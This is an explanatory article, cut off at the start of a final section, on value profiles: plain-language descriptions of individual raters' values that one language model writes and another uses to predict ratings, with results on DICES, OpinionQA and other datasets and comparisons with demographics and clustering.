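# Value profiles: describing individual raters' values in plain language for pluralistic alignment

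## What a value profile is and why individual raters matter

A value profile is a short, plain-language description of the values that seem to underlie one person's judgments. A language model writes the profile from a sample of the person's past ratings, and a second language model uses it to predict how that person will rate something new. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) proposed the method as a way to model disagreement between people instead of averaging their ratings together.

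Value profiles describe the values of raters (many papers call them "annotators"), the people who judge items for a dataset. A rater may decide whether a comment is toxic, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Developers train content filters and chatbots on such judgments, so it matters how they combine the judgments.

### One label for everyone

Several raters usually judge the same item, and on many items they disagree. The standard practice is majority vote, which makes the most common answer the "correct" label and discards the others. This works well when the disagreement comes from carelessness. If four out of five raters see a cat in a photograph, the fifth probably clicked the wrong button.

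Suppose five people read a conversation in which two old friends trade crude insults as a joke. Three call it harmless and two call it toxic. The dataset records only the majority label, "not toxic", which is the same label it would give a conversation that nobody minded. But the two dissenters may have had good reasons. They may think an insult does harm whatever the speaker meant by it, and would judge other conversations the same way. Sorensen and colleagues found a split of roughly this kind in DICES, a dataset in which 160 raters judged 990 chatbot conversations. One profile that fitted many raters began with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior", and another included "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional". A model trained on majority labels learns to treat one of these outlooks as correct and the other as an error.

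Which outlook prevails depends on who is in the pool of raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites a finding that changing the make-up of the jury, the panel whose answers count, altered 14% of toxicity classifications. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares what different demographic groups consider unsafe. The groups closest to the majority vote were Gen Z, college graduates, women and white raters, each of which was also the larger group in its category.

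A majority label can fail to reflect the views of many raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that 27 of the 82 raters who judged whether a text expressed disgust had very low agreement with the majority label (a kappa below 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same was true of more than 450 of 1,481 raters in a dataset of sentiment labels. Some may have misunderstood the task, but misunderstanding probably doesn't explain low agreement among about a third of all raters.

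The problems with majority vote arise on contested items. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), which uses two datasets for detecting sexism, reports that majority labels capture opinion well where the sexism is clear.

Chatbots have the same problem because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains them on people's choices between replies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that RLHF combines those choices into a reward signal that may mostly reflect the majority. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) had already objected in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting a model to the "average" preference treats meaningful differences between people as noise.

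### Pluralistic alignment

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues named the alternative pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with differing values and to treat those differences as legitimate. They define three forms it can take in a model, and one question is enough to tell them apart: should cities ban cars from their centres?

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, such as the case for cleaner air and the case for shopkeepers who need deliveries. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of policies the public finds acceptable. In the roadmap, an answer *y* to a question *x* is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(*x*) is the set of all such answers, and the model's response must include every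 answer in W(*x*) and no others. If the developers draw the window badly, the result is false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give such responses directly.

A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a perspective on request. The user supplies a question *x* and an attribute *a*, which might be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and the response has to follow from *a*. If asked to answer as someone who puts public health first, the model would probably support the ban. Developers must decide which attributes to allow. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes, since "answer as a Texan" treats thirty million people as if they held the same views.

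A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of Londoners support a ban, a model matched to Londoners answers yes 60% of the time when asked whether it should pass. Harmful opinions therefore appear in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's answers.

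The value-profile paper discusses pluralistic alignment in general terms, but on the most natural reading, value profiles directly serve the steerable form, because a profile is the attribute *a* written for one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts personalization to a single user as steerable pluralism. Value profiles serve the distributional form indirectly, because averaging the predicted answers of each person in a population gives an estimate of the population's spread. They do little for the Overton form, because the second model picks from a fixed list of answers and does not write an essay.

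The idea of steering a model with written values goes back to *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The project took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a model for moral judgments, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, holds 218,000 entries, each with a verdict on whether the value, right or duty supports or opposes the act. For example, honesty opposes lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. In a check on a tenth of the data, all three human annotators approved 91% of the entries. The group then trained a smaller open model, Kaleido, to produce and weigh such values itself. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) explains that this was not enough because the values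 were only a few words each, many of the situations were moral dilemmas, and the goal was now to steer to an individual. ValuePrism is also one of the six datasets in the value-profile experiments. There, each value, right or duty counts as a "rater" and GPT-4's verdicts serve as its ratings, so those results don't come from human raters.

### Whole population, group or individual

Sorensen and colleagues compare three ways to model disagreement. One of them, population modelling, predicts the spread of answers to an item, such as 60% "harmless" and 40% "toxic" for the joking friends. It represents disagreement as real, but it needs many raters on the same item and doesn't show who disagrees or why.

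Group modelling first sorts raters into groups, either by demographics or by how similar their past ratings are. Raters can agree more within a group than across the whole pool. But if the model then assigns each group one answer, it repeats the majority vote on a smaller scale and also risks stereotyping. Predicting a distribution of answers for each group avoids this, though it requires many raters from every group to rate the same item. Sorting by similar ratings also normally requires raters to have rated some of the same items.

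Individual modelling predicts what one person will answer. Sorensen and colleagues choose it for three reasons. Each prediction has a single right answer, so ordinary supervised training works. The raters need not have judged any of the same items. And a developer can combine individuals into any group or population, including mixtures that nobody had in mind when collecting the data.

The point about shared items matters in practice. The hate-speech data in the experiments contain about 37,000 ratings of 19,000 comments. That is roughly two per comment, far too few to learn the spread of opinion on any one of them. In the chat-preference data, no two raters judged the same item.

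Modeling individual raters has drawbacks. A rater has a single right answer only to the extent that they are consistent with themselves, according to a footnote in the paper. Privacy is also a concern. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which gave each annotator a separate output component (a "head"), already warned that tying individuals to a model of their biases may be undesirable in work as sensitive as hate speech. That design also has heads only for people whose ratings were in the training data, whereas a written description can go into the prompt for anyone.

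What should the description contain? The paper tests four *rater representations*, meaning four options for what the predicting model learns about the rater:

- nothing (∅), so that the best the model can do is predict the general spread of answers;
- demographics (*D*), such as age, education and political party, which turned out to help little outside a survey of political opinion;
- demonstrations (*Eₙ*), that is, *n* of the rater's past ratings, which the prompt shows as examples;
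- a value profile (*V*).

A person could write their own value profile or produce one through a survey. Rating datasets rarely include value profiles, so Sorensen and colleagues infer them from the demonstrations.

### From ratings to a profile and back

The method needs a dataset that records which rater gave which rating, with at least four ratings per person. The experimenters randomly assign half the raters to training and half to testing, and repeat this with five different random divisions. They also randomly split each rater's own ratings into a fitting part and a held-out part. The size of the fitting part is random too, from two ratings to all but two, so some profiles rest on very few ratings and others on many, much as they would in practice.

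The *encoder*, the language model that writes the profile, then receives the fitting part and instructions to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs the rater may hold. These should be general beliefs that would carry over to other situations, and the encoder is allowed to guess: "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." Sorensen and colleagues tried three encoders: two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model (9 and 27 billion parameters) and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

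The *decoder* makes the predictions. It is the pretrained version of Gemma 2 9B, and its prompt contains the profile, a new item and the permitted answers. Its output is a probability for each answer. In training, the experimenters adjust the decoder's weights to reduce the loss

−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *v*),

where *x* is the item, *v* the rater's profile and *y* the answer the rater really gave. The loss is near zero when the decoder put almost all its probability on the right answer, and it grows quickly when the decoder was confident and wrong. Training makes only one pass through the data, which Sorensen and colleagues consider important for calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the decoder is right.

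Each of the other rater representations has its own decoder, trained in the same way and scored on the same held-out ratings. Any difference in loss should then come from the information each decoder received about the rater.

The paper calls the whole arrangement an autoencoder, a system that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The name fits loosely, because this system has to predict *other* ratings by the same person rather than reproduce its input. A profile that merely restated the ratings it was based on would be of limited use, which explains the request for general beliefs.

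Only the decoder is trained. The encoder is prompted without further training, and the paper gives three reasons. Prompted models already worked well, producing profiles that kept over 70% of the useful information in the demonstrations. Leaving the encoder unchanged also keeps the profiles readable to humans and keeps the encoder general, rather than tuned to the quirks of one dataset.

Readability seems the most important of the three. If both models trained together with prediction as the only goal, they could develop a private code, in which some odd phrase reliably signalled "rates everything toxic" but meant nothing to a reader. With a frozen encoder, the decoder has to work with words in roughly their usual sense. This may reduce accuracy, and Sorensen and colleagues list training the encoder as future work.

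An invented rater shows how the pieces fit together. Dana, who does not exist, has rated twelve chatbot conversations as "toxic", "not toxic" or "unsure". The random draw puts seven of them in the fitting part and five in the held-out part. Among the seven, she let pass a conversation full of swearing and a crude joke about a politician. She marked as toxic a courteous message arguing that women make poor engineers, and another that gently mocked an accent. The encoder turns the seven ratings into a list:

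- tolerates profanity and blunt language
- objects to generalizations about groups, even polite ones
- cares more about who gets hurt than about tone
- may think that public institutions are fair game for jokes

The last line is a guess from one joke about one politician.

Dana belongs to the test half, so the decoder has never trained on any of her ratings. It now gets one of her held-out conversations, in which a user remarks, very politely, that immigrants from a certain country tend to be dishonest. The decoder that knows nothing about the rater gives "toxic" a probability of 55%. With the profile, the figure is 85%. Dana did answer "toxic", so the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.16. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.)

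The next held-out conversation contains a joke about priests. Dana's brother is a priest, and she marked it as toxic. Nothing in the seven ratings hinted at this, and the guess about institutions points the wrong way. The decoder gives "toxic" 40% without the profile and 20% with it, so the loss rises from 0.92 to 1.61. Whether profiles are worth having depends on the average over thousands of such hits and misses. (Had Dana been in the training half, her five held-out answers would have served to adjust the decoder.)

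A developer can estimate how a population would rate the polite remark about immigrants by running it through the decoder with a hundred different people's profiles and averaging the results. The average might be 70% "toxic" and 30% something else, whereas a majority vote would record only "toxic". The profiles also give a readable account of who is likely to choose each rating.

### Comparison with constitutional AI

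Value profiles resemble constitutional AI, a method Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training a model to follow written principles. Both put values into plain sentences and make a model act on them. But Sorensen and colleagues stress that constitutional AI centres on a single set of principles, whereas every rater can have their own value profile.

A constitution prescribes how a model should behave towards everyone, and its drafters choose what goes in it, whereas a value profile is a hypothesis about one person. That hypothesis can be false, as it was about Dana and the priests, but she could read and correct it because it is in plain language. Value profiles are more similar to "inverse" constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which infers principles from people's preferences, much as the encoder does. A system could also use a constitution and value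 profiles together. The roadmap already assumes that users will customize AI systems within common guardrails. A constitution could set those guardrails, and profiles could vary the model's behaviour within them.

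## Predicting ratings: profiles compared with a rater's past answers

Instead of a written profile, the decoder can use the rater's past ratings as demonstrations. Sorensen and colleagues compared the two approaches on six datasets. Demonstrations led to better predictions on all four large datasets, though profiles kept most of the benefit.

### The six datasets

Every dataset asks for a choice from a short list of answers. The sizes below are those left after filtering and sampling.

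| Dataset | What the raters judged | Possible answers | Items | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion-survey questions | 2–6 | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | hate speech in online comments | 2 | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | toxicity of chatbot conversations | 3 | 990 | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | morality of everyday situations | 3 | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
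| Habermas-Likert | UK political opinions | 7 | 1,100 | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | the better of two chatbot replies | 2 | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 |

Conclusions have to be based on the first four datasets, because Habermas-Likert and PRISM have fewer than 10,000 ratings each. Their decoders may have trained too little, and their test sets are small. PRISM raters also gave fewer than six ratings each on average, so there is very little to write a profile from.

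### Usable information

Accuracy is a crude measure here, because it ignores how confident the decoder was. Sorensen and colleagues therefore also measure *usable information*, which they adapted from a 2020 theory by Yilun Xu and colleagues:

I(*g*(*R*) → *Y* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *g*(*R*))

*Y* stands for the ratings, *X* for the items and *g*(*R*) for the rater representation the decoder receives. H is the lowest average loss that a decoder of the given kind can reach. The estimate is the difference in average held-out loss between decoders with and without the rater representation.

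An encrypted list of Dana's ratings contains as much information as the plain list, but none of it is usable because the decoder can't read it. In ordinary information theory, a summary never contains more information about a person than the ratings behind it, but it may present that information in a form the decoder handles better. A profile could therefore contain more usable information than the demonstrations it came from.

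On OpinionQA the average losses were:

- 0.987 nats with no information about the rater
- 0.870 with a profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro
- 0.829 with up to 32 demonstrations

The profile's usable information is 0.987 − 0.870 = 0.117 nats, and that of the demonstrations is 0.987 − 0.829 = 0.158 nats. The ratio, 0.117 / 0.158 = 74%, is the *information preserved*. The geometric mean probability that the decoder gave to a rater's real answer was about 37% with no information about the rater, 42% with the profile and 44% with the demonstrations.

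A decoder that knew only how common each answer is across the whole survey would have a loss of 1.290 nats. Reading the question lowers that loss by 0.303 nats, well over twice the further reduction from adding the profile. On DICES, reading the conversation and then adding the rater's profile each lower the loss by 0.074 nats, so the rater matters about as much as the conversation.

### How much a profile keeps

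These are the results for the large datasets, again with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. "Most demonstrations" means up to 16 on DICES and up to 32 on the others.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, most demonstrations | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
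| DICES | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

On OpinionQA, a profile predicts ratings as well as eight demonstrations do, with a loss of 0.870 for both. On Hatespeech-Kumar and DICES, a profile's loss falls between those of four and eight demonstrations, and on ValuePrism a profile does about as well as 16.

Raw ratings predict better than profiles because a summary has to omit details, some of which will matter later. OpinionQA has only 77 questions, so a past answer may concern almost the same subject as the new one, and the decoder can use it directly. Raw ratings also reveal habits that have little to do with values. If Dana answers "unsure" whenever a conversation is long, seven examples might show it, while a list of her beliefs probably would not.

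A side experiment supports the same conclusion. Habermas-Likert is the only one of the six datasets in which people also explained their answers in their own words, and Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict those explanations. Demonstrations helped, but profiles gave no significant improvement. Some people begin every explanation with the same phrase, and some always write at length. Examples show these habits directly. However, the dataset is small, so the decoder may have needed more training.

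### Testing the 70% claim

The claim that profiles preserve over 70% of the useful information is correct for the four large datasets. It needs several qualifications, though.

The 100% mark is set by the number of demonstrations at which the experimenters stopped, and predictions were still improving at that point. Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations on OpinionQA raised usable information from 0.143 to 0.158 nats. If the benchmark had used half as many demonstrations, the same profiles would have scored 82% on OpinionQA, 87% on Hatespeech-Kumar and 83% on DICES. If it had used twice as many, they would probably have scored below 70% on at least one dataset, since their DICES score is only just above 70%.

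The comparison also favors profiles because they can draw on more ratings. Sorensen writes in his dissertation that the ratio is exact because the profile and the demonstrations come from the same examples, but the encoder received every rating in a person's fitting part, while the decoder received at most 32 of them. The difference is small on Hatespeech-Kumar, where raters gave about 43 ratings each. DICES raters gave about 400, so a typical profile there summarizes about 200 ratings and still predicts less well than 16 raw ones. Summarizing that many ratings is also a practical merit of profiles, because 200 conversations would make a very long prompt.

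A larger qualification is that, on the three datasets with human raters, profiles remove only about a tenth of the decoder's total uncertainty (0.117 of 0.987 nats on OpinionQA, 0.060 of 0.569 on Hatespeech-Kumar and 0.074 of 0.668 on DICES). The largest sets of demonstrations remove 14–16%. The remaining uncertainty must come partly from people's inconsistency with themselves, which no description could remove, and partly from facts that a better description could include, such as Dana's brother being a priest. The experiments can't show how much comes from each.

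The ValuePrism results stand out, with a third of the uncertainty removed and 94% of the information in past answers preserved. Each of its artificial raters has one idea behind all its ratings, so an encoder that guesses the idea has nearly all the information it needs to predict them. People's ratings are less uniform, so the ValuePrism results are little evidence of how well a profile would describe a person.

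In ValuePrism, unlike in any human dataset, the true profile is known, so the decoder can be tested with it. The decoder gains 0.358 nats from the name of the actual value, 0.305 from 32 demonstrations, and 0.286 from the encoder's guess at the value. So a few well-chosen words can improve predictions more than 32 examples can, at least when a single value produced the ratings. This suggests that a better encoder could narrow the gap between profiles and demonstrations on human data, though perhaps no short text would capture a person's true profile.

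The two small datasets give odd percentages. On PRISM, profiles preserve 220% of the usable information. This figure can exceed 100% in principle, but here the cause is noise. Eight demonstrations gained only 0.009 nats and the profile 0.020, with margins of error of 0.004 to 0.008 on the underlying losses, so the ratio of the two gains is very uncertain. On Habermas-Likert the figure is 52%, and a profile raised accuracy only from 24.8% to 25.8%, a gain of about twice the margin of error.

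### Does a bigger encoder write better profiles?

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that value profiles improve with scale. The information preserved by each encoder supports this on two of the large datasets.

| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 43% | 76% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 18% | 33% | 76% |
| DICES | −14% | −36% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 72% | 78% | 94% |

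Performance rises steadily on Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism. On OpinionQA, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did as well as Gemini, perhaps because political outlook explains so much of how people answer the survey and is easy to identify.

On DICES, predictions were worse with the Gemma profiles than with no information about the rater. A decoder could learn to ignore a useless profile, but the DICES decoders trained on only 80 people. With so little data, a decoder can pick up accidental links between a phrase and a handful of raters, which then mislead it about other raters. The 9B encoder's result is within the margin of error, but the 27B encoder did worse, and its result is harder to dismiss. The length of the input may be part of the problem, because the encoder had to find a pattern in some 200 conversations per person.

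Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead also can't be attributed to size alone, because the model belongs to a different family and was trained differently. "Improves with scale" is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, since the comparison includes only two sizes of one family and one model from another.

All three encoders are 2024 models, and far stronger ones now exist. A stronger encoder would probably write better profiles, especially on DICES and Hatespeech-Kumar, where the choice of encoder mattered most. But the percentage preserved might not rise, because a stronger *decoder* could also learn more from raw demonstrations. Every experiment used the same 9-billion-parameter decoder, so the results don't show which effect would be larger.

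### Raw answers in the prompt: Opt-ICL

Sorensen's next system for predicting individual raters used demonstrations instead of profiles. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system, which they entered in Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a competition for systems that model how annotators differ. Its two tasks were to predict each annotator's label and to predict the spread of labels on each item.

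Opt-ICL starts from Gemma 3 12B, a newer model than the decoder in the profile experiments. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain, to make it better at learning from examples in a prompt. They then trained it on the competition data, with one person's ratings in each training text. To predict how a person will rate a new item, the system fills a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens with that person's past ratings (16 to 35 on average, depending on the dataset) and adds the new item at the end. For the second task, it mostly averages the individual predictions.

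It ranked first overall in both tasks. The table shows the results for predicting individuals' answers, and lower scores are better. The irony and inference scores are error rates, and the other two measure how far the predicted answer is from the real one on a scale.

| Dataset | Most frequent label | Opt-ICL, one example | Opt-ICL, full | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPIco (irony) | .316 | .305 | .289 | .300 |
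| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | .239 | .185 | .156 | .172 |
| Paraphrases | .362 | .216 | .119 | .080 |
| VariErrNLI (inference between sentences) | .345 | .321 | .270 | .124 |

Opt-ICL ranked first on the irony and sarcasm datasets, which have hundreds of annotators each. Another system beat it on the other two datasets, which have four annotators each and far less training data.

The one-example column shows how much the system depends on demonstrations. On MultiPIco, giving it only one demonstration removed more than half of its advantage over always guessing the most frequent label. Across both tasks, using one demonstration significantly lowered performance in seven of eight comparisons, while removing demographics made little difference.

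The paraphrase result is the most striking. Removing the examples from the prompt nearly doubled the error, even though the prompt included an identifier for the annotator and the model had already trained on 400 ratings by each of the four people. In principle, the model could have used that training to predict each person's ratings, but seeing a person's ratings in the prompt evidently helped far more than having trained on them.

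Sorensen and Choi's win shows that demonstrations are a strong basis for predicting individuals, and that averaging those predictions is a good way to estimate a population's spread. They did not test profiles, so we can't conclude from it that demonstrations would beat profiles on the competition data. Their setting was easier in one respect, because nearly all the test annotators had appeared in the training data, whereas the profile experiments tested on raters who had not. The tasks concern irony, sarcasm and the meaning of sentences, where a list of someone's values would probably help less than it does for toxicity or politics.

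A profile could shorten the system's prompts and draw on more of each rater's answers. The system took 23 and a half hours on one graphics processor to predict the 18,693 test ratings in MultiPIco, partly because its prompts are so long, though Sorensen and Choi had not optimized for speed. MultiPIco annotators also gave about 120 training ratings each, but only about 16 fit into a prompt. An encoder could read all 120 once and summarize them in a paragraph.

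### Training the profile writer

The value-profile experiments gave the encoder no feedback on whether its profiles helped. By contrast, *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe users as one step towards writing replies that suit them. The model receives a few of a user's choices between pairs of replies, writes a description of the user, and then answers a new question using both the choices and the description. For instance, it might describe someone who would rather take the children to a museum than go on a bar crawl as family-oriented, and then suggest a family-friendly plan for a trip to Mexico.

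Training a model to write descriptions of users requires a way to score those descriptions. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices by synthetic people, each of whom had a known written description, and rewarded the model for writing descriptions closer in meaning to the known one. According to the paper, writing a description raises the model's performance to the level it reaches when given the true description.

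In tests with up to 1,500 synthetic users, judges preferred FSPO's personalized replies to those of an unpersonalized model 87% of the time. In a controlled study with real people answering open-ended questions, the figure was 70%. The second result matters more because it shows that skills learned on synthetic users carry over to real ones. Neither figure isolates the effect of the trained description, because FSPO's model also received the user's raw choices and the model it was compared with had no information about the user. FSPO is also designed to produce replies people like rather than to predict their ratings.

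Singh and colleagues also point out that when a profile is inferred from choices between two replies, each choice supplies at most one bit, so *N* choices can distinguish at most 2^*N* kinds of user. Two binary ratings, the minimum in the value-profile experiments, can distinguish only four. An encoder that writes eight bullet points from two such ratings guesses most of them from its general knowledge of people, and training can only make those guesses better on average.

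Their reward would be hard to use with actual raters because they come without a correct description to compare against. The natural substitute is the decoder's loss on held-out ratings. Using that loss would train the encoder to do what value profiles are meant to do, but it would also bring back the risk that the encoder writes in a private code. Rewarding closeness to a description in ordinary English avoids that risk because a reader can understand the target.

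## Grouping raters: profiles compared with demographics

Many datasets record their raters' age, sex or education, and a developer can use these without a person's past ratings. In the value-profile experiments, demographics helped a lot with a survey of political opinion but very little with toxicity or hate speech. Sorting raters into a few groups that each share one value profile worked better than sorting them by any single demographic fact, although the difference was small on political opinion.

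### What demographics add

Sorensen and colleagues trained one decoder on all the demographic fields in a dataset, others on a single field each, and another on both demographics and a profile. The table gives the usable information in nats.

| Dataset | All demographics | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 |

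DICES records gender, country, race, age group and education. Hatespeech-Kumar has 18 fields, some closer to attitudes or experiences than to demographics, such as whether the rater thinks toxic comments are a problem. Including that field lowered the loss by only 0.001 nats, so a rater's general opinion about toxicity evidently does little to help the decoder predict which comments the rater will consider hateful rather than rude.

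The most useful demographic field in Hatespeech-Kumar was how important religion is to the rater. It gave 0.010 nats, more than all 18 fields gave together. The decoder had only about 430 people to train on and may have picked up accidental patterns in the extra fields, so the figures for "all demographics" are probably a little low. But even the best single field gave only a sixth of what a profile gives.

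On OpinionQA, demographics alone did slightly better than a profile alone, and the two together did as well as giving the decoder 32 of the rater's past answers. Most of the information they give the decoder overlaps, though. Adding a profile to demographics gained 0.030 nats, about a quarter of what the profile gained by itself.

Nearly all the demographic information on OpinionQA comes from politics and religion. Political ideology alone gave 0.091 nats, party 0.069 and religion 0.022. Race and marital status gave 0.004 each, and sex, income and education 0.002 each. Sorensen and colleagues also tested two bundles of fields, an "identity" bundle that gave 0.015 nats and a "value" bundle that gave 0.106. Religion alone gave more than the whole identity bundle, so the religious and political fields presumably belong to the value bundle.

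People who call themselves conservative are describing their values, so OpinionQA's ideology field is something like a one-word value profile. This makes OpinionQA less of an exception than it looks. Even on this survey, the identity bundle contains only about an eighth as much information as a profile.

### How the clustering works

Sorensen and colleagues then grouped raters by profile. They wanted to find the common outlooks behind disagreement, to avoid excessive personalization, and to ease the privacy concerns that come with writing a profile of each person. All the members of a *profile cluster* share one profile. The procedure has six steps:

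1. Draw 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. Run the trained decoder on every item with every candidate, and store the probabilities. For the 990 conversations in DICES, that takes 99,000 predictions.
3. For each training rater *r* and candidate *v*, add up the losses on the rater's fitting ratings: L(*r*, *v*) = Σ −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *v*).
4. Choose a set *C* of two, four or eight candidates that makes Σ*ᵣ* min L(*r*, *v*) as small as possible, where the minimum is over the profiles *v* in *C*. This is the total loss when every rater gets whichever profile in the set suits them best.
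5. Train a new decoder on the training raters, using their cluster's profile instead of a personal one.
6. Assign each test rater to the profile in *C* with the lowest loss on their own fitting ratings, and predict their held-out ratings from it.

Step 4 is too large to solve by brute force because there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100. The algorithm starts from an initial set, holds all but one profile fixed, and replaces that one with the candidate that lowers the total loss most. It repeats this for each profile in turn and stops when a full round changes nothing. This finds a good set but not always the best one. The swaps take little compute because the algorithm needs only the stored probabilities.

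Suppose Dana, the invented rater who tolerates swearing but not slurs on groups, is in the pool with two other invented raters, Omar and Priya. Their total losses under three candidate profiles are:

| Rater | A: tolerates almost everything | B: objects to slurs on groups | C: moderately strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Omar | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Priya | 6.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

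If everyone had to share one profile, the algorithm would choose C, which suits nobody especially well. With two clusters, it chooses A for Omar and B for Dana and Priya, and the total loss falls to 6.5. The algorithm has to choose the profiles jointly because the best pair doesn't include the best single profile.

The algorithm can put Dana and Priya in the same cluster even if they never judged the same conversation. Ordinary clustering needs raters to have items in common. This algorithm compares each person's answers with the decoder's predictions for the items that person rated, and the decoder can predict how someone who objects to slurs would rate any conversation.

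### How many outlooks there are

The table shows the information preserved by clusters and by personal profiles.

| Dataset | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | Personal profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

On DICES and OpinionQA, sorting raters into two clusters preserves more than half of the usable information in their past answers, even though it records only one yes-or-no fact about each rater. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in these datasets may fall into a very small number of "modes".

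On DICES, eight shared profiles even predicted ratings better than personal ones, with a loss of 0.570 compared with 0.594. The difference is somewhat larger than the margin of error on either figure (0.013 and 0.014). There are two plausible reasons why a shared description might fit a person better than one written just for them.

The encoder writes a personal profile once, and the method never checks it against the rater's ratings. On DICES the encoder has to summarize around 200 conversations, so the profile can easily be inaccurate. Clustering tests every profile in the set against those same ratings and keeps the one that predicts them best, which would correct many of the encoder's mistakes.

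The other reason is that the DICES decoders were trained on only 80 people. With eight clusters, each profile comes with ratings from about ten people, rather than one as with personal profiles, so the decoder can more easily learn which ratings go with it. Giving each rater the best-fitting of all 100 candidate profiles would help separate the two explanations, because it would keep the selection by fit but remove most of the pooling.

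If pooling is the main cause, it has a drawback, because a decoder given only eight texts could treat each one as a label and ignore its wording. The sorting should avoid this problem, because steps 2 and 3 use the original decoder, which was trained on many different profiles.

Clusters did much worse on the other two datasets. Sorensen and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the algorithm missed the right groups or whether the raters there don't fall into a few types. For ValuePrism the second explanation is nearly certain, because its 4,500 artificial raters each stand for a different value, right or duty. It may also hold for Hatespeech-Kumar, where the cluster descriptions mention specific sensitivities such as "Profanity tolerance", "Discomfort with stereotyping" and "Acceptance of strong opinions". If these vary independently, three of them with two levels each produce eight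 types of rater, and ten would produce 1,024. Clustering needs a separate group for every combination, while a personal profile can list a person's position on each sensitivity.

### Clusters against the best demographic field

Sorensen and colleagues compared the clusters with the most predictive single field in each dataset. These are the results in nats:

| Dataset | Best field | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
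|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.091 (political ideology) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 0.010 (importance of religion) | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| DICES | 0.002 (country) | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

In his dissertation, Sorensen calls the clusters "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size. This is true for DICES, and for Hatespeech-Kumar with four or more clusters, but it is too strong for OpinionQA. There, four clusters contain only a fifth more information than ideology, and all the demographic fields together (0.128) contain more than eight clusters do. The comparison also favors the clusters, because assigning someone to a cluster requires some of their past ratings. A developer may have only demographics for a new user who hasn't rated anything.

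The clusters on OpinionQA are largely political. One consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals, although the decoder was never given anyone's ideology. A typical description is "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade".

On DICES, by contrast, the four clusters cut almost evenly across gender, country, race, age and education. With two clusters, the division is simply between tolerant and sensitive raters. With four, more nuanced views appear, such as "Context and intent matter". The dataset has only 160 raters, so a moderate demographic difference between clusters could go unnoticed. But Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work that clustered people by their responses and also found groups that cut across demographics. (An appendix to the preprint prints the DICES descriptions under OpinionQA and other datasets too. This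 is probably a copying error, because the main text describes quite different clusters for them.)

Large opinion surveys show a similar pattern. Desmet et al. (2023) grouped people by their values, using surveys from 81 countries between 1980 and 2020. Differences in values within these groups were about a tenth as large as within groups based on gender, income or ethnicity. This is partly because sorting people by their values necessarily produces groups with similar values. The profile clusters avoid this circularity because the experimenters score them on held-out ratings. Desmet et al. also report that political parties in the United States have become increasingly aligned with the value-based groups. If so, party and ideology may predict opinions well in OpinionQA partly because of when and where the survey took place.

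### Whether values are more a person's own

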